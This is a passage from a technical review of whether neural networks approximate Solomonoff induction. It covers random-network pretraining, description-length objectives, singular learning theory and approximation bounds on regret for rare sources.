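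### Random neural networks as a source of programs

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses randomly initialised LSTMs instead of random programs. Bloem passes random characters through one random network, feeds the output to another, and so on. Each pass removes some randomness and adds structure, such as characters that recur. He then trains a transformer on the results.

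Bloem proves that this process can imitate a universal machine. Some setting of an LSTM's weights carries out one step of the machine, and small changes to those weights don't alter the result, so a randomly drawn LSTM has some chance of being one that works. A chain of n such networks, plus one to set up the input and one to read off the output, performs n steps. The distribution of outputs therefore *dominates* the distribution from a universal machine run for n steps, meaning that it gives every output at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the machine does. That fraction is

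$$p(r)\,p(f)^n\,p(s)$$

where p(f) is the chance of drawing a network that performs one step, and p(s) and p(r) are the chances of drawing the ones for set-up and reading.

The fraction shrinks exponentially with n. If p(f) were 2^−100, imitating 1,000 steps would add 100,000 bits to the regret bound. Bloem accepts that the result holds for any fixed number of steps but not for the unbounded Solomonoff prior. The result shows that the method can in principle produce any computation but gives long ones almost no weight.

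The experiments are more encouraging than this bound. Bloem trained transformers of several sizes on about 20 million random sequences of 512 characters. Without further training, he tested them on Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript code and the Linux source code. He compared them with a Markov model that counts which characters follow which within the same context. The transformers predicted the text and code substantially better than the Markov model, and they improved with size.

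On most of the synthetic tests, though, the transformers did not beat the Markov model. One of these tests repeats a very simple pattern of six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse. A perfect predictor would need 0.5 bits per character, because half the characters are fully determined. The transformers failed to solve it, and Bloem writes that a truly universal model should have no problem with such tasks. He calls the word "universal" in his title a slight overstatement.

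When Bloem trained a pretrained transformer on Wikipedia or Linux code, it reached its final performance about a million sequences earlier than one that started from random weights. Both ended at similar levels, and the comparison doesn't count the 20 million synthetic sequences used in pretraining, which are worthwhile only if many later tasks share the benefit. Bloem also tried the random-program data of Grau-Moya and colleagues with much larger limits on memory, program length and running time. Random LSTMs worked better, perhaps because graphics processors run them faster and so produce more structure per second of computing time.

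Other work has found similar benefits in ordinary language models. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on 164 million tokens from cellular automata before training them on text. For models with 400 million to 3 billion weights, this improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made training up to 1.6 times faster. It even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a small language model benefited from early training on simple list operations. Data on combining sets helped with both English and code, while data on sorting helped only with English.

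These studies support the idea that computational structure carries over to human text. But a narrow family of automata or list operations is far from universal, so the gains aren't evidence that universality helps. The networks may instead learn a few skills, such as copying and comparing, faster from a small amount of well-chosen computation than from text.

A universal predictor must also be able to run candidate programs. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a small transformer trained on random programs learned to execute human-written ones step by step, including programs for binary multiplication and for solving logic puzzles. However, the transformer received the program as input, whereas a Solomonoff predictor receives only the output and has to infer the program, which is harder.

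### From random programs to internet text

With a sampler like BrainPhoque, we know the probability of every program. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for human text, and nobody has shown that it meets the conditions on Q. Zenil and colleagues, who are among the critics, raise the same difficulty, arguing that the set of programs a trained network implicitly covers may not be universal and is hard to characterise.

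The internet leaves out the output of most programs, but this is not decisive because any finite data set does the same. There are about 280 million ten-instruction BrainPhoque programs, so a sample of 64 million will probably miss any particular one. A network trained on synthetic programs must therefore generalise to programs it has never seen, just as a language model must. The theorem on Q avoids this problem only by assuming unlimited samples.

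A predictor could give every program a positive probability, and so meet the definition of universality, yet learn nothing useful from a context of ordinary length. A source with a probability of 2^−10,000 satisfies the theorem's condition, but its regret bound is 10,000 bits. The process behind human text arguably meets the condition, because a person could in principle write out the output of any program. The practical question is how much weight human text gives to the sources that people want a model to predict.

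Human data has an advantage over random programs as training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that books, code and conversations are well aligned with the tasks people care about, while a universal machine may give those tasks very little weight. Bloem noticed that training on Wikipedia or Linux code improved predictions on his other data sets, and suggests that such varied sources are rough approximations to a universal distribution. The result offers some support for this idea, but his other data sets were mostly text, code and simple patterns, which have much in common with Wikipedia and Linux.

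Grau-Moya and colleagues propose mixing the two kinds of data, which could complement each other. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for mixing them. A network with a small average error can still have large errors on sources that are rare in its training data, and generating more examples of those sources gives them more weight.

### Outside the training distribution

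Feder and Urbanke tested a transformer on a source that had no weight in the training mixture, so the regret bound did not apply. They trained it on sequences of 64 labels, each of which stood for a pair of values that evolved independently. This time the assignment of labels to pairs was always the same. For the test, they shuffled the labels and gave the network no indication of the change. Each label in the new sequences still depended only on the previous one, but the two values no longer evolved independently.

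An exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior gives weight only to sources made of two independent processes, so all its hypotheses are wrong for the shuffled source. Feder and Urbanke calculated that in one setting this would leave it with a regret of 2.237 bits per symbol, no matter how long the sequence became. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's regret was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. A much cruder method, counting which label follows which, would eventually have learned the shuffled source.

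In that experiment, the network closely followed the Bayesian predictor even where both failed. The theory does not guarantee this, and a test with longer sequences had a different result. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of 256 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 1,024 from the same kinds of source.

| Predictor | Up to 256 symbols | From 256 to 1,024 symbols |
|---|---|---|
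| Context Tree Weighting (exact) | Optimal | Still optimal |
| Largest LSTMs | Close to optimal | Degrade mildly |
| Largest transformers | Match the exact algorithm | Fail badly |

The table covers the variable-order Markov sources, for which the exact algorithm is available. Transformers also deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256 on the algorithmic tasks and on the output of random programs, and were often ten times worse than the other networks. Both larger and smaller transformers failed.

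The likely cause is the way these transformers represent position. Each place in the sequence has its own numerical code, and the codes for places after 256 never occurred in training. An LSTM has no such codes and applies the same update at every step. A different way of representing position might therefore reduce the problem, so the test does not show that all transformers would fail. The exact Bayesian algorithm works the same way at every position. The test shows that a network can match it almost perfectly on the training distribution without learning a form of it that works outside that distribution.

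This makes success on new tasks hard to interpret. In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues offer two explanations for why large language models handle so many different sources. The training data may be broad enough to cover tasks that seem new, or the architecture may happen to generalise well beyond the data. Only the first supports the claim that human text makes the learned mixture nearly universal, and they consider the question open.

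### An experiment that could settle it

The experiments described so far either use synthetic training data or lack an exact standard for comparison. A decisive test would be to train a network on natural data and then measure its regret on programs of known complexity.

Researchers could start with a fixed universal machine and a limit on program size small enough for an exact calculation. Running all 280 million ten-instruction BrainPhoque programs for 1,000 steps each takes about 280 billion steps, which ordinary computers can easily handle. Adding up the weights of the programs that fit a sequence gives the exact prediction of the bounded Solomonoff predictor. Researchers would then train the same architecture, in several sizes, on three collections: the machine's output, a broad mixture of human text and code, and a narrow collection such as news articles.

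The test sequences should come from programs whose output does not appear in any of the collections, and simple counting should not be enough to predict them. The most informative measurement would be how total regret grows with sequence length. If broad human data is universal enough, the regret of the network trained on it should level off for nearly every program. It could level off higher than for the network trained on the machine's output, because the two networks start with different priors, but the difference should not keep growing with sequence length, and broader data should shrink it.

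If human data is not universal enough, regret should instead keep growing for whole classes of programs, as it did when Feder and Urbanke shuffled the labels, and making the network larger should not fix this. The network trained on the machine's output is an essential control. If it fails on the same programs, the architecture or the training is the problem, and researchers would learn little about the data. If it succeeds where the network trained on human data fails at every size, human data lacks something that scale alone would not supply. Either result would apply only to programs within the chosen limit, so researchers would have to raise the limit and see whether the pattern holds.

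## Does training favour short programs?

The experiments on synthetic data test how a network with fixed weights adapts to a new sequence in context. Sutskever and Furman instead claimed that training, which sets the weights, searches the programs a network can run and tends to end at a short one that explains the data. *The Scaling Hypothesis* relies on the same tendency when it argues that a network shown enough sums will learn to add instead of storing the answers. The log-loss has no term for program length, so any preference for short programs must come from something other than the loss.

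### Turning a trained network into programs

A trained network is not itself a program that prints a particular text, but an arithmetic decoder can turn it into one. Wan and Mei, whose 2025 paper claims that training approximates Solomonoff's prior, build on this fact. As Zenil and colleagues describe the construction, each program combines the trained model with the arithmetic code of a text x, the information needed for decoding, and a random seed s. A universal machine that runs the program prints x. Different seeds give different programs for the same text, and their total weight is

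$$\overline{M}_\theta(x) \;=\; \sum_{s} 2^{-\ell(\bar f_\theta(x,s))} \;\le\; M(x)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and f̄ for the finished program. The inequality holds because M(x) adds up the weights of all programs that print x, and these are only some of them. If training lowers the log-loss on x by one bit, the arithmetic code becomes one bit shorter and each program's weight doubles. Lower loss therefore pushes the left side up towards M(x), and in this sense Wan and Mei interpret training as making programs shorter.

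The inequality is correct but not specific to neural networks. If gzip replaces the network, the resulting programs also have a total weight of at most M(x), and any improvement to gzip would raise that total too.

Zenil and colleagues object that a rising lower bound need not converge to the quantity it bounds. Suppose x is the first million binary digits of π. A program of perhaps 1,000 bits prints them, so M(x) is at least about 2^−1,000. A network that finds no pattern in the digits has a log-loss of a million bits, so its programs have a combined weight of at most about 2^−1,000,000. If more training saved 100 bits, that weight would rise by a factor of 10^30 but still fall short of M(x) by a factor of about 2^998,900. The problem is worse for prediction, which uses the ratio M(xa)/M(x), because lower bounds on the two terms put no limit on their ratio.

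According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of the work, which Mei and Wan submitted to a 2026 conference, adds an explicit assumption that the constructed weight is already close to M on the text so far. Under that assumption, the network's next-token probabilities are close to Solomonoff's. But this presupposes an answer to the question the claim was supposed to settle, which is whether a trained network's programs account for most of M. Zenil and colleagues still see the construction as complementary to their own argument, since it shows how a trained model could be one component of a program-based predictor.

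The construction also leaves open whether gradient descent finds a network that is itself simple, because the loss does not include the bits needed to describe the network.

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose the more modest hypothesis that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than other existing predictors do. This is a comparison between predictors, not a theorem about training, and it could be true even if every existing predictor were a poor approximation.

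### Adding program length to the objective

If the loss has no term for program length, developers could add one. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ask what such a term would have to look like. They use a two-part code, which counts the bits for the network as well as the log-loss. For inputs X that the receiver already has and labels Y that the receiver needs, the total length is

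$$L(h) \;=\; -\log_2 \alpha(h) \;-\; \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

where h is a setting of the weights and α is a prior over settings. The last term is the ordinary training loss. Standard training minimises only that term, which amounts to treating all weight settings as equally long. A network with a billion 16-bit weights then takes 16 billion bits to send, whether it computes a simple rule or stores a telephone directory.

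The difficulty is choosing α. A prior that rewards weights close to zero, for example, makes some regularities cheap to express and others expensive, and the objective then gives the network little reason to learn the expensive ones. Shaw and colleagues want a prior under which no computable regularity is too expensive. They call a family of codes *asymptotically optimal* if, for every limit R on time and memory,

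$$\min_h L_R(h) \;\le\; \min_f \big\{ K_R(f) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; f) \big\} \;+\; c$$

Here K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the model f within the limits, and the constant c does not depend on the data. So the best network must compress any data set about as well as the best program that fits within the same limits. As the limits grow, the right side falls to the best that any computable model can achieve, up to a constant.

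Shaw and colleagues prove that such a family exists for transformer encoders, a type of transformer that reads a whole input at once and classifies it. They use ALTA, a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights, to build a transformer that simulates a universal machine. Most of its weights act as an interpreter. The program z for the machine to run is a row of trainable vectors placed in front of the input. Adding layers allows more computing steps, and lengthening the row allows longer programs. The prior gives zero probability to every weight setting that doesn't correspond to a program. It gives the setting for each program z a probability of 2^−|z|, where |z| is the program's length, so sending the network takes exactly as many bits as sending the program.

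The proof builds Solomonoff's weighting into the prior, so it shows that a suitable objective exists, not that ordinary training uses one. A transformer restricted to imitating a Turing machine would also waste its ability to do arithmetic in parallel. Shaw and colleagues therefore construct a more flexible objective, under which weights take few bits to send if they cluster around a few shared values, and almost none if their exact values don't matter. They prove that this objective is asymptotically optimal too, and standard optimisers can be applied to it directly.

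The second proof requires all layers to share the same weights. Without sharing, the upper bound on description length grows with the number of layers, even if the program stays short. Storing the program in the large matrices inside each layer, instead of in front of the input, makes the bound grow with the square of the program's length, so a 1,000-bit program might take on the order of a million bits. These bounds come from particular constructions, and better ones may exist. But most large language models do not share weights between layers, so the favourable bound does not automatically apply to them.

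Shaw and colleagues tested the flexible objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A short program solves it for sequences of any length. They compared transformers trained from random weights with one whose starting weights they had built by hand with ALTA. The last column of the table gives accuracy on sequences unlike those in training, mainly longer ones.

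| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the training labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary log-loss | Not counted | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | With description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | With description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The objective ranks the solutions correctly, since the hand-built network has a description more than 3,000 times shorter and is the only one that generalises. But the optimiser found nothing close to it. Shaw and colleagues saw a similar failure in a smaller experiment on a two-layer network. One possible cause they identified was that the learned prior had collapsed to a single cluster of values, whereas the hand-built solution used several tight clusters. A better optimiser might avoid this.

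The first row is more relevant to ordinary pretraining. The architecture could represent an exact solution, and the training data were consistent with it, yet training produced a solution that fitted every example but did little better than guessing outside the training range. Parity is known to be unusually hard for transformers, so this result cannot be generalised to all tasks. But it does rule out the claim that gradient training reliably finds the shortest program the architecture can represent.

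### Why simple functions take up more room

Even if all weight settings are treated as equally long, functions can differ in complexity. Many settings compute the same function, and a random setting is more likely to compute a function that many settings share. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) uses this to connect algorithmic information theory with *singular learning theory*, a theory of Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings behave alike.

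Suppose a machine runs 100-bit strings as programs and ignores whatever follows the end of the program. If a function needs 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so about 2^80 strings compute it. A function that needs 30 bits leaves 70 free, so about 2^70 strings compute it. A string chosen uniformly at random is therefore about 1,024 times as likely to compute the 20-bit function as the 30-bit one, the same ratio as in Solomonoff's prior.

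Networks have a similar redundancy. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. If both weights are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, their product is within 0.01 of zero in 5.6% of cases, but within 0.01 of 0.5 in only 0.7%. When a is almost zero, b can take any value, but for the product to be near 0.5, b must be close to 0.5/a. With only one weight, both probabilities would be 1%. So the extra weight adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it makes a multiplier near zero eight times as likely as one near 0.5.

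Singular learning theory measures this kind of redundancy with a number called the *learning coefficient*. A network's average error is below a given tolerance in some share of weight space. Halving a small tolerance shrinks that share by a factor of about 2^10 if the coefficient is 10, and about 2^100 if it is 100. Solutions with low coefficients therefore occupy far more of the weight space at small tolerances, so a Bayesian learner favours them over equally accurate solutions with high coefficients.

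### Bounds for Bayesian learning

Bushnaq first derives a bound for programs with limited resources. The learner receives inputs one at a time and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. Its hypotheses are all programs of a fixed length that stay within given limits on memory and running time, and they all start with the same weight. For any program p\* in this set,

$$\text{learner's expected log-loss} \;\le\; C(p^*) \;+\; \text{expected log-loss of } p^*$$

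where C(p\*) is the length in bits of the shortest implementation of p\*. The proof is the same as for any Bayesian mixture, because the strings that implement p\* make up at least 2^−C(p\*) of the prior.

The true source may be too slow for any program in the set to compute, so p\* need not match it. Suppose p\* is 5,000 bits long and has an average excess loss of 0.05 bits per label. After 100,000 labels, the learner's excess loss is at most 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000 bits. The first term is the length of p\*, which is fixed, and the second is its total excess loss, which keeps growing as long as p\* keeps making errors. The bound is therefore useful only if some fast program predicts well. Bushnaq observes that this seems to be true of many real problems but does not know why. Moving to a different universal machine adds the length of an interpreter and increases the running time from t steps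 to the order of t log t.

For neural networks, regions of weight space take the place of programs. The learner starts with a uniform prior over the weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. For any weight setting w\* and any tolerance ε,

$$\text{learner's expected log-loss} \;\le\; C(w^*,\varepsilon) \;+\; N\varepsilon \;+\; \text{expected log-loss of } w^*$$

where N is the number of labels. To find C(w\*, ε), take the share of weight space whose networks agree with w\* to within ε bits on every possible input, and then take −log₂ of that share. If a good network's region makes up 2^−500 of the space at a tolerance of 0.001 bits, then over 100,000 labels the learner loses at most 500 + 100 = 600 bits more than that network. A larger tolerance would reduce the 500 and increase the 100.

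Bushnaq's bound doesn't require all examples to come independently from one distribution, as the main theorems of singular learning theory do. It therefore also covers a classifier that learns from outdoor photographs of animals and then classifies indoor ones, provided that some network in the space is good at both. But the networks in the region have to agree on every input, not just on average over the training data, which makes the region smaller and the bound weaker. The bound also limits only the total loss, so the classifier could incur much of the permitted 600 bits just after the photographs change from outdoor to indoor.

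These bounds would make Bayesian learning on networks a form of bounded Solomonoff induction if networks and programs could replace each other as easily as two programming languages can. Bushnaq divides this into two conjectures. The first is that programs can replace networks with a fixed overhead, which is probably true because a universal machine with enough time can simulate any network. The reverse conjecture is that every short program has a correspondingly large region of weight space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for networks in general, because the definition of a network includes families of polynomials, and there is little reason to expect these to behave like programs.

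The reverse conjecture might still hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since these can simulate a universal machine with limited resources. Bushnaq tried to prove this but found it hard to stop the unused weights, whatever their values, from disturbing the computation. The attempts ended with the program's length multiplied by a factor greater than one. If that factor were two, a 100-bit program would be guaranteed a share of only 2^−200 instead of 2^−100, and its regret bound would double. The bound would still be finite, but in Grau-Moya and colleagues' setting, where the hypotheses are deterministic programs, changing the weight of each program of length ℓ from 2^−ℓ to 4^−ℓ destroyed universality.

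### What changes with gradient descent

All these bounds describe a learner that keeps every weight setting and adjusts how much each one counts as data arrive. Gradient descent starts from a single random setting and moves in small steps that lower the loss. It is more likely to reach large regions of the weight space than small ones, which is a reason to expect similar results from the two methods. But a solution can occupy a reasonable share of the space and still be nearly impossible to reach by small steps.

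Hidden parity is an extreme case. Each input is 100 random bits, and the label records whether an unknown subset of those bits contains an odd number of 1s. There are 2^100 subsets, so a Bayesian learner that gives them equal prior weight has a total loss of at most 100 bits. After 120 examples, the chance that any wrong subset fits them all is below one in a million, and ordinary linear algebra finds the right one quickly. Gradient descent struggles because any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that is wrong about one bit is therefore no more accurate than one that is wrong about fifty, so the loss gives almost no indication of which way to move.

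Most tasks give more guidance than this, and on some of them gradient descent behaves much like a Bayesian learner. Mingard and colleagues compared the two directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using networks that classify strings of seven bits. There are 128 such strings, which can be labelled in 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, ways. If a network has seen the labels of 64 strings, about 2 × 10^19 functions fit those labels, and a learner with no preference among them would do no better than chance on the other 64.

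Mingard and colleagues estimated how often randomly initialised networks compute functions of different complexity. Combining this prior with how well the functions fit the data accurately predicted which functions stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, would find. Moving the networks from an ordered to a chaotic regime weakened the prior's bias toward simple functions. This is the best evidence here that volume in weight space matters for ordinary training, though the networks were small and the task was far simpler than modelling text.

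Language models also have a bias toward simplicity before training. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum et al., 2024) found that both pretrained and randomly initialised language models are more likely to generate low-complexity sequences. At least part of the bias therefore comes from the architecture and how engineers choose the starting weights. Training may then preserve or strengthen this bias, or it may still end at a complicated solution, as in the parity experiment.

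### Preferring simple functions and counting program bits

A preference for simple functions is a much weaker property than Solomonoff's weighting. Solomonoff's prior favours a function with a 20-bit program over one with a 30-bit program by a factor of 1,024. The factor would be about 2.6 if each extra bit divided the weight by 1.1, and about a million if each extra bit divided it by four. All three priors prefer simple functions, but they lead to very different amounts of regret.

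The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, and Mingard and colleagues find that the networks' bias toward simple functions is just strong enough to cancel that growth, roughly as Solomonoff's weights do. However, Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so they estimated it with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which detects repeated patterns. Zenil and colleagues argue that such evidence can be circular. If a compressor and a network are both sensitive to repetition, their agreement may show only that they detect the same repetition. Using a compressor also replaces the choice of a universal machine with a hidden choice of a more restricted one.

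Seven-bit inputs are also too small to test whether networks favour short programs whose output has no visible repetition. A function on them is a table of 128 bits, and a program that prints the first 128 binary digits of π may itself be longer than 128 bits. At this size, a table with hidden algorithmic structure can look random by either measure, so the test requires larger objects.

In their experiment with 48 sequence generators, Zenil and colleagues also tried to separate good compression from finding the right program. Context Tree Weighting had an average log-loss of 0.81 on the next bit, compared with 6.89 for the small transformer. Yet it predicted only 53.8% of the later bits correctly, compared with the transformer's 54.4%, and identified one of the 48 generators. The gap in log-loss is less impressive than it looks, because always answering 50% would give a loss of at most 1,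 and the transformer's score mostly reflects confident mistakes after training on 16 bits. Still, Context Tree Weighting's low accuracy supports the narrower point that a method can encode the next bit much better than a rival without getting any closer to the rule behind the sequence.

Even in the network with two weights, a shorter program does not always mean a larger volume of weight space. The network strongly favours zero, which is also the simplest multiplier to describe. But multipliers within 0.01 of 0.4137 take up about 27% more of its weight space than those within 0.01 of 0.5, although 0.5 has the shorter description. Volume depends on how freely the weights can vary without changing the function. Bushnaq's bound applies to this network, as to any other, but the number of bits it assigns to a function depends on the architecture and need not match the length of the function's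 shortest program.

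## Do the guarantees survive approximation?

Even if training favours short programs, the resulting network will only approximate the ideal mixture. According to the argument from scale, the gap closes as networks improve, and they come to share the mixture's guarantees. But the main guarantee, a total regret of at most log₂(1/w) bits on any source with prior weight w, applies to the exact mixture. Li and Teng proved that a close approximation does almost as well as the mixture on average over sources, though it can do far worse on an individual source that is rare in training.

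### The bound for a single source

Li and Teng describe the approximation gap by a number η. A predictor ρ is within η bits of the mixture ξ if

$$D_{KL}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\;\le\;\eta$$

where the divergence covers a whole sequence, not a single symbol. It equals the predictor's excess log-loss on its training distribution, so it is the quantity that pretraining reduces.

For a source μ of prior weight w, let S(μ, ρ) be the predictor's expected squared error on data from μ, summed over all time steps. For the exact mixture, S is at most 0.69 × log₂(1/w). For any predictor within η bits of the mixture, Li and Teng prove that

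$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\le\;1.10\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The term η/w arises because η is an average over the training distribution. It sums the divergence between the two predictions after each possible history h, weighted by the probability ξ(h). If the data come from μ, the weights are μ(h) instead. Since ξ(h) is at least w × μ(h), the sum can grow by a factor of up to 1/w.

With η = 0.01, the new term is 0.02 for a source that makes up half the training data and 10,000 for one that makes up a millionth of it. Under the universal prior, w is about 2^−K(μ), so the term is about η × 2^K(μ) and doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

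### Failing after a rare prefix

Li and Teng show that this term is unavoidable by building a predictor that reaches it. Suppose a deterministic source begins with a prefix that has probability 2^−20, about one in a million, under the mixture. The predictor matches the mixture except along the path this source follows after the prefix, where it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each for the next N symbols.

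Each altered prediction diverges from the mixture's by at most one bit and comes up with probability at most 2^−20 under the mixture, so the total divergence from N altered predictions is at most N × 2^−20 bits. If η is 0.01, N can be as large as 10,485.

On data from this source, the prefix always occurs, so each of the 10,485 steps then adds (1 − ½)² + (0 − ½)² = ½ to the squared error, about 5,243 in total. The exact mixture's total error is below 14 if the source's weight is also about 2^−20. Yet the two predictors' average losses on the training distribution differ by less than a hundredth of a bit per sequence.

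The construction matches the upper bound when the prefix is about as improbable as the source itself. Li and Teng find infinitely many such sources under the universal prior. Each one prints m 1s, a 0, and then m bits chosen so that no program shorter than m bits prints the whole string. After that it prints 0s forever. The opening 1s encode the length of the arbitrary part, which makes the lower and upper bounds agree up to a constant factor.

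These sources are complex only because they start with arbitrary bits, and the altered predictor goes wrong on a run of 0s. The theorem therefore does not show that networks will fail on difficult or important sources. Li and Teng also choose a different predictor for each source. With a single predictor, one η has to cover the errors on all the sources. If there were 1,000 equally rare prefixes, a gap of 0.01 bits would allow only about ten bad steps after each.

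*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) proves that computable predictors can also reach the worst case, up to a constant factor. The proof puts no limit on the predictors' length or running time, and Suwandi leaves open whether such a limit, or an ordinary training procedure, would change the result.

### The average over sources

The picture is much better if we average over sources according to their training weights. Li and Teng prove an exact identity:

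$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S(\mu,\rho)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim w}\,S(\mu,\xi)\;+\;S(\xi,\rho)$$

The last term is at most η × ln 2. The identity holds because the mixture's prediction is the posterior-weighted mean of the individual sources' predictions, and moving away from a mean raises the average squared error by exactly the square of the distance moved.

With η = 0.01, the average excess is at most 0.0069. The source with the rare prefix fits within this limit because an error of 5,243 on a source with weight 2^−20 adds only 0.005 to the average. Averaging the single-source bounds would not give this limit, because each source would contribute w × η/w = η, and the sum over infinitely many sources would be infinite.

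### A correction to the loss decomposition

The difference between an average and a single source also affects an equation in the 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues. They divide a network's expected loss on data from a true source μ into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[-\log \pi_\theta]\;=\;H(\mu)+D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,M)+D_{KL}(M\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Here M is the Solomonoff predictor and π_θ is the network. The first two terms are correct, but the third is not correct in general. Adding and subtracting log M inside the expectation gives

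$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[-\log \pi_\theta]\;=\;H(\mu)+D_{KL}(\mu\,\|\,M)+\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log\frac{M}{\pi_\theta}\right]$$

The last term must be an expectation over data from the true source μ, but the printed version averages the same logarithm over data from M.

The bag with two coins shows the difference if the mixture over the coins replaces M. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, so the mixture gives heads a probability of 50% before the first flip. Suppose a network gives it 60%. The network's divergence from the mixture is 0.029 bits, so the printed equation gives a loss of 1.029 bits for either coin. The network's actual loss is 0.854 bits on the 80% coin and 1.205 bits on the 20% coin. The correct third term is therefore −0.146 bits for the first coin and +0.205 bits for the second, which average 0.029 bits. The printed equation holds on average over the training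 prior, but not for a particular source.

Feder and Urbanke use the correct form in their experiments with transformers. They define the gap between the network and the exact predictor as an expectation under the test source, and note that the gap can be negative when they fix some of the source's parameters.

The two versions can differ greatly on a rare source. In the rare-prefix example, the printed term is at most 0.01 bits, but the correct term is more than 10,000 bits, because the altered predictor loses one bit at each of the 10,485 steps while the mixture loses about 20 bits in total. Li and Teng's theorem limits the difference by showing that, over a whole sequence, the predictor's divergence from a source of weight w is at most 1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w) bits.

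The correction matters for the argument from scale because, under the corrected equation, the average loss can fall while the loss on a particular source rises. In the printed equation, the third term does not depend on μ, so closing the gap would lower the loss on every source by the same amount.

### Testing on a different mixture

Users rarely test a model on exactly the mixture that it was trained on. Suppose the test distribution gives no source more than C times its training weight. Li and Teng prove that the predictor's average squared error then exceeds that of the ideal mixture for the test distribution by at most

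$$\ln 2\,\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

If a family of tasks, such as proofs in one branch of mathematics, makes up 1% of the training data, a test on that family alone has C = 100. With η = 0.01, the total excess error is at most 8.9, however long the sequences are. About half of this bound would remain even for the exact mixture, because it also has to infer which family the tasks come from. The bound depends on the family's total share of the data, so it holds even if each task in the family is very rare. But it is again a bound on the average, so the error on a single task could still be very large.

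The formula also shows why the proportions of the training data matter more for real networks than for ideal ones. For the exact mixture, raising the family's share from 1% to 10% lowers the bound from 4.6 to 2.3. For a predictor with η = 1, the same change lowers it from 110 to 17. Li and Teng's case for adding synthetic data rests on this calculation. They apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a new task. If half of the fine-tuning data comes from the original mixture, C is 2 for both the old and the new distribution.

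These calculations hold η fixed, but changing the data may change how closely a network can match the mixture. Suwandi therefore cautions that such bounds do not show that moving data from one source to another will improve a trained predictor.

Changing the universal machine is another kind of distribution shift. If program lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, the weights of a source can differ by a factor of 2^c, and rescaling the weights to sum to one can contribute another factor of 2^c, so C can be as large as 4^c. For the exact mixture, a difference of 20 bits adds at most about 28 to the total squared error. For an approximation, the bound also contains η × 4^20, which is about 11 billion if η is 0.01. The known error bound for approximate predictors therefore grows exponentially with c, although defenders of Solomonoff induction usually treat the choice of machine as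 a fixed number of extra bits.

### How small is the gap in practice?

A gap of 0.01 bits over a whole sequence is much smaller than a gap of 0.01 bits per token. If a language model's loss were 0.01 bits per token above the optimum, η would be 10 bits for a text of 1,000 tokens. For the family with 1% of the training data, the bound on total excess squared error would then be about 811. The squared error can't exceed 2 per token, or 2,000 in total, so this bound guarantees very little. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the final divergence grew in proportion to sequence length.

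For the universal mixture, no single computable predictor can keep η bounded forever. Suwandi proves this with an argument like Putnam's, which builds a computable sequence on which the predictor always gives the next symbol a probability of at most 5/8. If that sequence has weight w in the mixture, the divergence after H symbols is at least 0.68 × w × H − 1 bits. For a large network, w would be so small that this growth would never be noticeable. But Li and Teng's assumption of a fixed η over endless sequences for the universal mixture cannot strictly hold for any one network.

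Limited memory can also set a lower bound on η. Suwandi's example is a source that outputs a random bit and then repeats it. A predictor that no longer has the first bit in its context incurs one extra bit of loss on the second symbol, and further training cannot reduce that loss.

A network trained on finite data may give zero probability to something that never occurred in its sample, which makes the divergence from the mixture infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the gap in squared error, and prove that the part due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. However, the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For 100 fair coin flips, this square is 2^−200, so the proof guarantees almost nothing until there are more than 10^60 training sequences. Real networks may learn much faster, but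 the theorem wouldn't explain why.

*Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses one hypothesis instead of averaging many, as training does when it ends with one set of weights. The learner repeatedly picks a model with a short two-part code. If its choice is always within a fixed number of bits of the best code, the total squared error stays finite, although the bound is of order 1/w, not log(1/w). If its choice is only within a fixed percentage, the total error can be infinite, because the allowance keeps growing with the data and a wrong model can stay within it forever. One percent of a million-bit code, for example, is 10,000 bits.

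The positive result also requires the learner to count each bit of the model at least as heavily as each bit of the data. With less weight on the model, the learner can memorize past data in the model and still fail to predict what comes next. Ordinary training doesn't count the model's bits at all, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

### What a lower loss guarantees

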